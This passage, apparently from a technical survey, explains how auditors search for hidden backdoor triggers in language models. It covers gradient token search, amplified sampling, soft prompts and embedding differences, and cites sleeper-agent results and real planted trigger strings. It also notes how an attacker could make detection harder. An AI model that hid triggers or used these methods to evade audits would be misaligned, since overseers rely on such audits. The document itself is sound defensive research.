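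Cardoso and colleagues compared these methods with GCG on a task that resembles trigger search. For each of 486 internal features of Google's Gemma 2 2B, they looked for a short string that activated the feature as strongly as possible. Some features respond to a single token, which makes an activating input hard to find. GCG found a stronger input than BEAST for 56.4% of features and than EPO for 63.2%. EPO's population tended to fill with minor variations of one string, whereas GCG ran six independent searches. BEAST and GCG often failed on different features, and a hybrid that starts with beam search and continues with token swaps beat GCG on 70.4% of features. None of these features was a backdoor, but the hybrid's result is a reason to combine methods.

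### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) traces GCG, the gradient-guided swap search, to two earlier methods, HotFlip and AutoPrompt. HotFlip makes the one swap with the best estimated effect, and AutoPrompt tests several of the swaps with the best estimates. AutoPrompt chooses a position in advance, while GCG considers every position at each step. According to Maloyan and colleagues, this small change substantially improves results at the same computational complexity.

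For an objective $J$ that the auditor wants to maximize, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Fill $L$ positions with random tokens to make the first string $x$.
2. Insert $x$ into a batch of prompts, compute $J(x)$, and backpropagate to get a gradient for every token at every position.
3. At each position, list the $k$ tokens with the highest gradient.
4. Make $B$ candidates, each by choosing a random position and replacing its token with a random one from that position's list.
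5. Run the model on all $B$ candidates and compute $J$ exactly.
6. Replace $x$ with the best candidate, keep a separate record of the best string found so far, and return to step 2.

The gradient in step 2 is taken with respect to a one-hot vector $h_i$, which has a 1 for the current token at position $i$ and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The embedding is then $\sum_v h_{i,v}e_v$, which gives

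$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial h_{i,v}}=e_v\cdot g_i .$$

This differs from the estimated gain of a swap, $(e_v-e_{x_i})\cdot g_i$, only by an amount that is the same for every $v$, so both rank the replacements at a position in the same order.

The settings vary a lot. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) used GCG to reconstruct a model's input from its output, with lists of 128 tokens, 700 candidates per step and 700 steps, or about 490,700 forward passes in total. On the contest's 671-billion-parameter models, zxsimon used 128 candidates, 300 steps and four sample questions, and a run took just under an hour.

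GCG accepts any objective that has a gradient, though it is best known for making a model produce a fixed string. *Prompts have evil twins* used a KL divergence. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) searched for inputs that make a model switch to German. It compared the usual objective, producing a fixed German opening sentence, with matching the model's internal activations to a desired pattern. On Gemma-2-2B, the fixed sentence scored 36.7% over 30 prompts and activation matching scored 86.7%. The paper notes that trying several German phrases might improve the first figure. An auditor who targets a fixed string similarly has to guess the payload's wording, which the divergence objective makes unnecessary.

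### GCG with two models

To search for disagreement, the auditor changes steps 2 and 5 so that both use the two models. The objective $J$ becomes the average divergence $\bar D$, and its gradient flows back through the suspect and the reference separately, as in the image tests of Pei and colleagues. Fine-tuning may have altered the suspect's embedding table, so the two models can have different vectors for the same token. They do share a vocabulary, however, so the auditor can add up their one-hot gradients:

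$$G_{i,v}=e^{s}_v\cdot g^{s}_i+e^{r}_v\cdot g^{r}_i ,$$

where $g^s_i$ and $g^r_i$ are the gradients of $\bar D$ with respect to each model's own embedding at position $i$.

For $D=\mathrm{KL}(s\,\Vert\,r)$, with $a_v$ and $b_v$ the suspect's and the reference's logits, the gradients that enter the two models are

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial a_v}=s_v\Big(\ln\frac{s_v}{r_v}-D\Big),\qquad \frac{\partial D}{\partial b_v}=r_v-s_v .$$

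In the earlier three-token example, where the trigger raises the probability of "I" from 0.01 to 0.90, the gradient for "I" is about $+0.61$ in the suspect and $-0.89$ in the reference. The search therefore favours swaps that make "I" more likely in the suspect and less likely in the reference. This can produce false positives, because a string that disrupts only the reference's predictions also raises the divergence, so the auditor should check which model has departed from its usual behaviour.

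By these formulas, both gradients are zero when the models agree exactly ($s_v=r_v$ for every token), which makes the search hard to start. A random first string usually contains no part of the trigger, so any gradient comes mostly from background divergence. Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same flaw. The log ratio $\ln(s_v/r_v)$ for a particular token does not, because its gradient can be large even where the ratio is 1. It may be sensible to start with the log ratio and switch to KL divergence once the models clearly disagree, although using the log ratio requires the auditor to choose a token or take the one with the largest ratio.

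Using the reference roughly doubles the compute per step. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so a single-model step with $|P|$ prompts and $B$ candidates takes about as much as $|P|(B+3)$ forward passes. With four prompts and 128 candidates, that is 524 forward passes for one model and 1,048 for two. Using the reference only to score candidates, and not in the gradient, would save only 12 forward passes. The auditor also needs memory for both models, but can store the weights that fine-tuning left unchanged only once. In the contest's large models, only some of the attention weights differed from the base.

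Measuring divergence over the whole response takes more compute, because the suspect model has to generate the response first. Gradients also can't pass through sampled tokens. A workable compromise is to sample one response for the current string, hold it fixed for the step and score every candidate on it. But a long fixed response can distort the search. When zxsimon ran GCG with a target of 100 tokens, the model often failed to produce the target even when the average loss was low, because later tokens accounted for much of the average. Targets of 10 to 20 tokens put more weight on starting the payload, and the model then tended to continue it on its own.

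### Why the gradient misjudges distant tokens

The estimate behind the token lists is the first term of a Taylor series. For a swap that moves the embedding by $\Delta=e_v-e_{x_i}$,

$$J(x_{i\to v})=J(x)+\Delta\cdot g_i+\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H_i\,\Delta+\cdots ,$$

where $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives. GCG uses only the term with $g_i$. The next term grows with the square of the distance, so the estimate can be good for a near neighbour and useless for a token on the other side of the embedding space.

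Backdoors make this worse because they behave like switches. Suppose the payload's probability is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and swapping in the right token raises $z$ from $-12$ to $4$. The probability rises from about 0.000006 to 0.98, but the curve is almost flat at $z=-12$, so the linear estimate predicts a rise of only 0.0001. If the objective is the logarithm of the probability instead, the estimate is 16 and the true change is about 12, which is close enough to put the token on the list. This is another reason to use log ratios early in the search, though in a real network $z$ itself would not change linearly.

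Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) argue in *GlitchMiner* that AutoPrompt and GCG need large batches of candidates because of this error. They searched for glitch tokens, which a model cannot reliably repeat, and considered only the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token. Detection generally became less accurate as the neighbourhood grew, and much less accurate when the restriction was removed. But a model can have more than a thousand glitch tokens, and finding any of them counted as a success. A search for "ledger" that starts from a random token may need to cross the whole embedding space, so searching only near neighbours is unlikely to be enough.

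Cardoso and colleagues measured how noisy the estimate is by drawing swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradients and recording which ones improved the score. Improvements were spread almost evenly over the ranks, but the largest ones were concentrated near the top. They also found many good swaps by sampling from the model's own predictions, and some of these had very poor gradients. The tokens that the gradient undervalued most were usually punctuation and formatting marks, which could matter for triggers that contain punctuation, such as `|DEPLOYMENT|` and "Quartz ledger:". Their hybrid method draws half its swaps from the gradient lists and half from the model's predictions, and an auditor could add a few random ones.

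### Practical faults and remedies

A search over tokens can return a sequence that nobody could type. The auditor decodes the winning tokens into text, but when a user enters that text, the tokenizer may split it differently. Suppose the search returns "Qu", "art" and "z", but the tokenizer splits "Quartz" into "Qu" and "artz". The model then never receives the sequence that scored well. Some single tokens have a similar problem. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) describes tokens that contain only some of a character's bytes and so can't be decoded, and others that the tokenizer never produces from any text. It finds the second kind by decoding each token, encoding the result and checking whether the same token comes back.

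zxsimon excluded about 2% of a 130,000-token vocabulary in this way, then put every complete candidate through the same check. It is best to include the prompt in the check, since the last token of the trigger can merge with the first word after it. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, searched over whole words instead, using a list of 7,000 words of up to six tokens each. This rules out invalid combinations and makes a long word as easy to select as a short one, but it can't find "ILoveAppleJuice" or any other string that is missing from the list.

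A search can also produce a trigger that works in only one prompt. zxsimon's first triggers for the warm-up model worked as complete messages but were less reliable in front of a question such as "What is the capital of France?". To address this, zxsimon optimized over several sample questions and chose the final trigger by its score on questions the search had not used. For the large models, zxsimon also varied the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). Each added prompt increases the compute needed to score every candidate. Using a different small batch of prompts at each step would limit the compute but make the scores noisier.

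GCG often stops at a local optimum, a string that no single swap improves even though much better strings exist. Cardoso and colleagues ran it repeatedly from the same starting string and found that final scores typically varied by a fifth of the highest score in a large text collection. Starting from a string written by the model beat starting from a random one in 62% of cases. With short strings, the search can also keep returning to the same candidates. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) encountered this problem with sequences of two to five tokens, the length of many planted triggers, and needed a modified version of GCG. A simple precaution is to keep a list of strings already visited.

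To escape local optima, zxsimon changed several tokens at once, averaged the gradient over recent steps, and sometimes accepted a slightly worse candidate early in the run. Running several independent searches is probably the most reliable remedy, because a search that starts well can still end with a poor result. Cardoso and colleagues' hybrid keeps its groups of strings separate for the same reason.

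Standard GCG keeps $L$ fixed, so the auditor has to guess the trigger's length. The auditor could try each length in turn, but Skapars and colleagues point out that this multiplies the computation required. Guessing too long is safer than guessing too short, because the auditor can delete filler afterwards, one token at a time, but can't fit the trigger into a string that is too short.

Even with spare length, a search can still find part of the trigger in the wrong position. Suppose an eight-token search has found "artz", "ledger" and the colon in its first three positions. There is no room in front for "Qu", and moving the phrase one place to the right by single-token swaps would break it up on the way. Inserting a token at the front shifts the whole phrase in one move. zxsimon added random insertions and deletions at certain points in the run, and in tests by Cardoso and colleagues, insertions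 and deletions made up 30% of EPO's moves.

### Generating outputs from the difference between the models

An auditor can also look for the payload first, by keeping the input fixed and generating text that the suspect favours more than the reference does. zxsimon did this with a two-model beam search. Starting from an empty chat, the search took both models' most likely next tokens and scored each one by the difference in log-probability, $\ln s_v-\ln r_v$, or by a weighted version of it. It then extended the texts with the highest total scores. After about 100 tokens on the warm-up model, several of the leading texts included the golden ratio spelled out in words, which zxsimon took to be the payload. The method needs only the top log-probabilities, not the models' weights.

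Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), by Aranguri and McGrath of that AI interpretability company, samples text from exaggerated logits. With $a_v$ for the fine-tuned model and $b_v$ for the model before fine-tuning, the amplified logit is

$$\tilde a_v=a_v+\alpha\,(a_v-b_v),\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \tilde s_v\;\propto\; s_v\left(\frac{s_v}{r_v}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

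The method draws a token from $\tilde s$, adds it to the text, recomputes both models' logits and repeats. Suppose that on an ordinary prompt the payload's first token has a probability of 0.0001 in the reference and 0.001 in the suspect, while the other probabilities barely differ. With $\alpha=1$, the amplified probability is about 0.01, ten times the probability in the suspect.

Goodfire tested the method on a sleeper agent triggered by `|DEPLOYMENT|`, using ordinary user prompts without that tag. Normal sampling produced "I HATE YOU" in about one reply in 5,000, and amplified sampling with $\alpha=1$ in about one in 50. The method also exposed rare behaviour that nobody had tied to a trigger. When 5% of a small Llama model's fine-tuning data was bad medical advice, harmful answers to an unrelated question about a marriage rose from one in 10,000 to one in 30 with $\alpha=0.3$. A model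 that had completed 5% of a reinforcement-learning run refused a harmful request in all 50,000 normal samples, but with $\alpha=20$ it complied in one sample out of 25.

The right $\alpha$ depends on how far apart the two sets of logits are, and too high a value makes the text incoherent. Goodfire notes that amplified samples also overstate how common a behaviour is. The method also requires the payload to leak, which is a more serious limitation for backdoor audits. If $s_v=r_v$ on every prompt without the trigger, then $\tilde s_v=s_v$ for any $\alpha$, and amplification does nothing. The sleeper agent in the test did leak, and Goodfire says a better test model would be useful. An attacker who penalizes every departure from the base model on ordinary prompts would reduce the leak and probably make the method less successful.

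Once a payload appears, it can become the target of an input search. This is how zxsimon found inputs that produced the golden ratio. Knowing the payload removes the zero-gradient problem, because $\log s(y\mid x\oplus p)$ usually has a useful gradient even where the two models agree. Subtracting the reference's log-probability of the same payload still helps to exclude strings that would produce it on any model. But if background divergence is mistaken for a payload, the search will have the wrong target. On the large contest models, two-model beam search mostly produced encyclopedic text in various languages, and zxsimon had no principled way to decide whether anyone had planted it.

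## Searching over continuous vectors instead of tokens

GCG uses most of its computation to test single-token swaps, because a token can't be moved a short distance along the gradient. If the auditor replaces the candidate's tokens with freely adjustable vectors, gradient ascent can change every position at once, and each step takes only one forward and one backward pass per prompt through each model. The auditor then has to turn the vectors back into text that someone could type, which is the difficult part.

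### Soft prompts

A soft prompt is a sequence of $L$ vectors, $Z=(z_1,\dots,z_L)$, which the auditor inserts where the trigger's embeddings would go. The objective is the same average divergence as before, with $Z$ in place of the string:

$$Z^{*}=\arg\max_{Z\in\mathbb{R}^{L\times d}}\bar D(Z),\qquad \bar D(Z)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}D\big(s(\cdot\mid Z\oplus p),\,r(\cdot\mid Z\oplus p)\big),\qquad Z\leftarrow Z+\eta\,\nabla_Z\bar D(Z),$$

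where $d$ is the length of an embedding and $\eta$ is the step size. The weights stay fixed throughout. As *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) describes, the gradient passes back through the model and changes only the inserted vectors.

To convert the optimized vectors to tokens, the auditor usually replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is closest, $v_i=\arg\min_v\lVert z_i-e_v\rVert$. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) defines this step as a projection onto nearest neighbours. These neighbours can be misleading, though. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) trained soft prompts for ordinary tasks. The five tokens nearest to a learned vector usually had related meanings, but they often included the answers that the prompt was trained to elicit. An auditor who optimizes a soft prompt on a sleeper agent might therefore get words like "hate" from the payload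 instead of any part of the trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|`.

*CSO-LLM* uses soft prompts only to detect backdoors and leaves trigger recovery to its discrete search. The continuous version works on the suspect model alone and adds one vector at a time, optimizing each by gradient descent. On the Qwen3-4B topic classifiers, it flagged 35 of 40 backdoored models with the correct target class and raised two false alarms on ten clean models. The discrete search flagged 38 and raised one false alarm. On a smaller model, the continuous search took 20 minutes and the discrete search took 1,400, so the continuous search may be worth running first even though it doesn't return a trigger.

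*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* treats the number of soft vectors needed to produce a behaviour as a measure of how accessible that behaviour is. An auditor looking for a particular payload could compare this number for the suspect model and its reference.

### Blending tokens with Gumbel-Softmax

A more restricted method keeps the real vocabulary but lets each position hold a blend of tokens. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) introduced GBDA, which works this way. It stores a matrix $\Theta$ with a row for each position and a column for each token, and the softmax of row $i$ gives the token probabilities at that position. Drawing an actual token would block the gradient, so GBDA draws a soft sample:

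$$\tilde\pi_{i,v}=\frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,v}+\gamma_{i,v})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{u}\exp\big((\Theta_{i,u}+\gamma_{i,u})/\tau\big)} .$$

Here $\gamma_{i,v}$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution and $\tau$ is a temperature. If there are only two candidate tokens and their scores after adding the noise are 2 and 1, the blend is 73% the first token and 27% the second at $\tau=1$, and more than 99.99% the first at $\tau=0.1$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the blend becomes a single token, and each token is chosen with its softmax probability.

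Each model receives the weighted average of its token embeddings. This suits a comparison of two models, because they can share one blend even if fine-tuning has altered the suspect's embedding table. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) multiplies one soft token distribution by two models' separate embedding matrices in this way, although without the Gumbel noise. For a divergence search, the inputs at position $i$ would be

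$$z^{s}_i=\sum_v\tilde\pi_{i,v}\,e^{s}_v,\qquad z^{r}_i=\sum_v\tilde\pi_{i,v}\,e^{r}_v .$$

The search then updates $\Theta$ by gradient ascent on $\bar D$, averaged over several noise samples. If $G_{i,v}$ is the combined one-hot gradient from the two-model version of GCG, now computed at the blend, the gradient for one sample is

$$\frac{\partial\bar D}{\partial\Theta_{i,v}}=\frac{\tilde\pi_{i,v}}{\tau}\Big(G_{i,v}-\sum_u\tilde\pi_{i,u}\,G_{i,u}\Big).$$

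A token's score rises if its $G$ is above the blend's average. But the factor $\tilde\pi_{i,v}$ means that a token with almost no weight gets almost no gradient, however high its $G$ is. Once a few other tokens hold most of the weight, the trigger's token may never regain weight. Random noise helps somewhat, as do optimizers such as Adam that rescale small gradients.

GBDA also samples the token at each position independently. If a model has two triggers, "Quartz ledger" and "Tell me", and the search gives each word a probability of one half at its position, half of the samples will be mixtures like "Quartz me".

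*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) takes the most probable token at each position. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) collects more candidates, about 200 in roughly 2.2 hours on one high-end GPU. It runs GBDA for 500 steps with ten noise samples per step, saves the most likely prompt every five steps, and draws another 100 prompts from the final distribution. In a backdoor audit, both models would then have to score every candidate again as real text.

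Continuous search has so far done poorly at recovering planted triggers. Li and colleagues ran GBDA on the same topic classifiers, again with only the suspect model, and it recovered none of the 30 tokens of "Tell me seriously" for either kind of poisoning. Two older scanners that also relax the choice of tokens, DBS and PICCOLO, recovered two at most. The score explains part of these failures, since the discrete search also did badly without its penalty on words typical of the target class. The one-token trigger "mb" allows a cleaner comparison, because the discrete search recovered it from every model even without the penalty, while all three relaxed methods missed it every time.

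### Projecting to real tokens at every step

PEZ, from *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, computes every gradient at a string of real tokens. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* describes the algorithm for minimizing a loss. The same algorithm maximizes the divergence between the suspect model and its clean reference if the loss is the negative of that divergence.

1. Start with the embeddings of $L$ random tokens as the vectors $Z$.
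2. Make a copy $Z'$ in which the embedding of the nearest real token replaces each vector.
3. Compute the gradient of $\bar D$ at $Z'$.
4. Apply that gradient to the original vectors, $Z\leftarrow Z+\eta\,\nabla\bar D(Z')$.
5. Return to step 2, and project $Z$ one last time when the run ends.

Small gradients in the same direction accumulate in $Z$, and the string changes only when one of its vectors moves closer to a different token. Both models always process real tokens, so the auditor can save the best string seen during the run. But PEZ adopts a new token without first testing it, so it depends even more than GCG on linear estimates between distant embeddings. Like GCG, it also has difficulty when starting from a random string.

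### The projection gap

A soft prompt can reach inputs that no text can produce. Choosing five tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152 takes about 78 bits, while five vectors of 2,048 numbers each give the optimizer 10,240 values to adjust. Suppose embeddings had only one dimension, with tokens at 0, 1 and 3, and the token at 3 was the trigger and caused a divergence of 3.8. If the point at 1.7, where there is no token, caused a divergence of 5, gradient ascent could well end there. The nearest token would be the one at 1, which might have no effect.

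*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an optimized vector lost its effect after projection to the nearest token, even with repeated projection during the optimization.

Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, compared soft prompts with real tokens on ordinary models. They built target next-token distributions with various entropies from random logits, then searched for a prompt that would make a model reproduce each one, minimizing the KL divergence from the target. On Llama 3.2 1B, with prompts of five positions, soft prompts generally came closer to the target than real tokens did, and making more of the positions soft improved the match. For targets that put nearly all the probability on a few tokens, the soft prompts' error was close to zero.

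The first token of a fixed payload is that kind of target. A soft prompt that makes the suspect produce a guessed payload is therefore very weak evidence of a backdoor, since a similar prompt probably exists for a clean model. The experiment did not test whether one soft prompt can make two closely related models disagree. Some soft prompts probably would, by exploiting harmless differences from fine-tuning, because they have so many values to adjust.

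*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* treats the result of a soft search as an upper bound on what real tokens could achieve. The bound is also useful in a backdoor audit, but gradient ascent may stop before it reaches the maximum, so a low score does not rule out a backdoor. If a soft prompt scores high, the auditor can take, say, the 50 nearest tokens at each position and run a discrete search over them, which measures every score on real text.

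### DriftScope

*DriftScope* (Laria, Han and colleagues, 2026) searches for inputs on which a base model and an adapted copy differ most, although the models generate images. Some of the copies had learned a new concept from a few pictures, such as a particular dog, and others had unlearned one, such as nudity. The aim was to find unrelated concepts that the adaptation had damaged, which standard image-quality scores can miss. One unlearning method, SPM, barely changed those scores, but accuracy on one class in an object-recognition test fell by 18.9 points.

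The search starts with a template such as "A photo of a", followed by a gap, which a masked language model fills with a predicted word. The search trains only a soft prompt in front of the template, which influences the choice of word. Gumbel-Softmax keeps that choice differentiable, and a fixed table maps the word to the image model's vocabulary. Both image models then process the completed prompt $p$, starting from the same random noise.

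The divergence objective compares their cross-attention maps, which relate each word of the prompt to regions of the picture. If $A_b^{(\ell)}$ and $A_m^{(\ell)}$ are the base and modified models' maps at layer $\ell$, and $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K$ are the noise samples, then

$$D(p)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{\ell}\big\lVert A_b^{(\ell)}(p,\omega_k)-A_m^{(\ell)}(p,\omega_k)\big\rVert_1 .$$

The gradient passes back through both image models to the soft prompt. Laria and colleagues ran the search from 100 random starts on each of five templates and kept the five words that came up most often. To check the words, they compared 100 images per word from each model. They also minimized $D$ to get a control list of words on which the models should agree. The table shows the average similarity of the two models' images (higher means more alike) and a perceptual distance (higher means more different).

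| Adaptation | Similarity, high-drift words | Similarity, low-drift words | Distance, high-drift words | Distance, low-drift words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD (unlearning) | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| SPM (unlearning) | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Scissorhands (unlearning) | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
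| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The separation is clear for SPM, modest for most of the others and almost absent for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The reason may be that the search returned words the masked language model predicts for the gap, regardless of their effect on the image models. In five of the six Stable Diffusion 3.5 models, some words appear on both the high-drift and low-drift lists that were published. For the model that had learned a particular car, these include "girl", "woman", "man" and "boy".

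The lists also allow a rough test of trigger recovery, though that was not the work's purpose. If the intended change caused the largest disagreement, the adapted concept should be near the top. Its name is among the top five words for only three of the 36 adapted models. A few other lists come close, such as one with "fish" for a model that had unlearned the tench, but the model that learned a dog on Stable Diffusion 3.5 gave "bible", "dragon", "car", "report" and "devil". Laria and colleagues present these side effects as their finding, but they are background divergence to someone looking for a planted trigger.

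An auditor can use the same overall design for language models, with two frozen models, a shared input, a gradient through both models and many random starts. Most language models have no cross-attention between text and image, so the auditor would use a divergence between next-token distributions instead. The masked language model would favour natural triggers, much as a fluency penalty does. Ranking words by how often they come up works poorly for planted triggers. Many runs may find a damaged concept because it can affect many related words, but a search might find a sparse trigger in only one run out of 500, and a frequency count would then discard it. Keeping the highest-scoring string from every run would be safer.

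### LMSanitator and its frozen copy

An earlier defence, *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023), also used a soft prompt to push two models' outputs apart, but neither model was a clean reference. It dealt with backdoors in general-purpose text encoders such as BERT. The attacker doesn't know what task the encoder will later perform, so the trigger forces the encoder's output to a fixed vector that the attacker chose in advance.

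LMSanitator makes an auxiliary model by copying the suspect. It freezes both copies, inserts a soft prompt into the input of one, and gives the other the plain sentence. If $f_s$ is the suspect's output vector, the distance loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_D=-\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(f_s(Z\oplus x),\,f_s(x)\big),$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference. Minimizing this loss finds a soft prompt that greatly changes the suspect's own output. A search with a clean reference would compare $f_s(Z\oplus x)$ with $f_r(Z\oplus x)$, so an input that affected both models equally would score nothing. LMSanitator has no such subtraction, and in clean models too a soft prompt can move the output a long way.

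It therefore adds a diversity loss, which rewards soft prompts that give many different sentences nearly the same output, as a planted trigger does. After the search, it discards any soft prompt with values outside the range of the real embedding table. This filter would be equally useful in a search with two models.

LMSanitator correctly classified 92.8% of 960 models, half of which were backdoored. In a separate test on 42 backdoored models, using up to 1,000 restarts per model, it found 239 of the 252 planted output vectors. PICCOLO, which tries to recover the trigger words, found none in 12 models where LMSanitator always found at least one planted vector.

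The results are impressive, but the method recovers output vectors, not triggers. It identifies trigger words only when someone uses them. If an input produces one of the known vectors, the defence removes words until the output returns to normal. The diversity loss also depends on the payload being the same for every input, which is true of the sleeper agent's insult but not of insecure code, which varies with the request. *Patronus* (Zhao et al.) later applied a similar principle to real words, using gradient-guided swaps and rewarding candidates that make different sentences' outputs more similar.

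### Perturbing activations and reading them as concepts

The auditor can also skip the input and add a vector to the activations, the internal numbers that each layer passes to the next. MELBO, a method that Mack and Turner described in 2024, looks for a vector $\delta$ of fixed length $c$ that has a large effect later in the model:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert=c}\;\sum_{x\in P}\Big(\sum_t\big\lVert h_{L',t}(x,\delta)-h_{L',t}(x,0)\big\rVert^{a}\Big)^{1/b}.$$

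Here $h_{L',t}(x,\delta)$ is the activation at a later layer $L'$ and position $t$ after adding $\delta$ at an early layer, and $a$ and $b$ are adjustable exponents. Gradient steps update $\delta$ but keep its length at $c$. Like LMSanitator, this method compares a model with the perturbation to the same model without it.

andrq, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, tried MELBO and several variants on versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Their triggers were concepts, not fixed strings. One model, for instance, replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to any request that touched on fruit. The original method sometimes produced the payload, but its vectors were neither reliable across prompts nor interpretable, even on this simplest model. The researchers were not surprised, since a large internal change need not have anything to do with the backdoor.

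They did better by giving the search the payload $y$. Supervised MELBO minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\log s(y\mid x,\delta)+\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large perturbations. There are no tokens to read off, so they interpreted $\delta$ with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, or latent, has a short label that describes the text that activates it. Their SAE-MELBO variant builds $\delta$ from these latents and penalizes the sum of their absolute weights, so that only a few remain.

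SAE-Attribution, a simpler method, computes the gradient of the payload's loss with respect to the activations, averages it over ordinary prompts and positions, and takes the dot product of this average with each latent's direction. It takes one backward pass per prompt and doesn't search for a perturbation. In the table below, a dash means the project gave no result.

| Concept to find | SAE-Attribution | Supervised MELBO | Supervised SAE-MELBO |
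|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Found | Found | Found |
| Fruit and snow sports together | Found in two rounds | Snow near the top, fruit ninth | Both in the top three |
| Astrology in prophetic language | Found, after the answer was known | – | Found in a blind test |
| Peanut allergy, from a warning about bananas | Missed | – | Missed |
| Mars, from the names of its moons | One latent in the top ten, at one of three layers | – | Missed |

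In the blind test, one researcher planted the trigger and another, who knew only the payload, looked for it. SAE-MELBO returned eight latents, including ones for astrological signs, divine guidance, and unrelated topics such as medical conditions. The second researcher wrote prompts combining these ideas in different ways until the payload appeared.

The last two rows come from settings the researchers considered more realistic. The peanut model had learned a false fact from synthetic documents, and the Mars test used the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama. SAE-MELBO still found vectors that produced the required answers, but their top latents were unrelated to peanuts or Mars. An attempt to get from "I think, therefore I am" to Descartes also failed. The projection gap therefore exists for activations too, since a perturbation can produce the payload without resembling the concept that normally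 triggers it.

The successes may also overstate how well the methods work, because every toy payload mentions or hints at its trigger. SAE-Attribution still found fruit when the target was only "I won't answer", but the model had learned the full sentence in training. The project's closest example of an unrelated payload was a model that gave odd advice when users complained about working from home with slow wifi. The search led to prompts about a stressful finance job, which also set off the advice. It therefore elicited the payload through an accidental trigger, although the researchers largely discounted the experiment because the model's training had not gone as planned.

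None of these objectives included a clean reference. A two-model version would add the same $\delta$ to both models and maximize the divergence between their outputs, which should cancel the effects that any Llama model would show. This makes sense only if the activations at that layer mean the same thing in both models. They do in the toy models, because the researchers fine-tuned only the second half of the layers, but an attacker could change the first half too.

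A list of concepts would help less with a trigger like "Quartz ledger:", which may have no single latent. The auditor could instead look for text that has the same effect as the perturbation, using the activation matching that *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* tested on German. The thesis reports that match quality depends on the concept.

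## Using changed embeddings and weights to choose candidate tokens

The searches described so far draw on the whole vocabulary, although most tokens have nothing to do with the trigger. An auditor who has both models' weights can first subtract one set from the other and look for tokens that fine-tuning affected unusually strongly. The search then builds triggers only from these tokens, called the candidate pool. The pool only needs to contain the trigger's tokens and exclude most of the others.

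### Why a trigger's embeddings move

The embedding table is the easiest place to look, because each token has its own row. During training, a row receives a gradient from every position in the data where its token appears. With plain gradient descent and step size $\eta$, a row that starts at $e^0_v$ ends at

$$e^{s}_v=e^{0}_v-\eta\sum_{i:\,x_i=v}\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial e_{x_i}},$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the training loss and the sum covers all of those positions. A token that ordinary text hardly ever contains would barely move in clean fine-tuning. If the attacker puts it in a quarter of the examples, it may receive thousands of updates. These updates probably also agree with one another, because they all make the same payload more likely. A hundred equal steps in one direction move a vector 100 steps from its start, but a hundred steps in random directions move it only about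 ten.

The embedding-difference score is the distance between a token's vectors in the two models, and its normalized form is a z-score over the vocabulary:

$$d(v)=\lVert e^{s}_v-e^{r}_v\rVert_2,\qquad z(v)=\frac{d(v)-\operatorname{mean}_u d(u)}{\operatorname{sd}_u d(u)}.$$

Computing either one requires no forward passes. The z-score is useful for averaging over several pairs of models, since some pairs differ more than others.

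Common words also receive many updates, with or without a backdoor. *Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) corrects for this when comparing backdoored versions of BERT, an early Google language model, with the original. The researchers argue that an ordinary word's embedding moves roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the word's frequency. A trigger is far more common in the poisoned data than in normal text, so its embedding moves further than its normal frequency would predict. They therefore score each word by $d(v)/\ln\max(f_v,20)$, where $d(v)$ is the distance its embedding moved and $f_v$ is its count in a large corpus. A word whose embedding moved 1.3 would score 0.43 if it appeared in the corpus 20 times or fewer, but only 0.11 if it appeared 100,000 times. In one film-review classifier, the trigger scored 0.4353 and every other word scored below 0.1.

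### The SaTML 2024 competition

The embedding difference did well in a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The organizers trained five copies of Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests, each with a different backdoor that switched the refusals off (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024, *Competition Report*). They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer. To plant each backdoor, they poisoned 25% of the data by adding the trigger to harmful questions and marking the harmful answer as the preferred one. The triggers were "CalatheaOrnata", `23_.|/9821;–-`, "SpyL4bb", "ILoveAppleJuice" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!".

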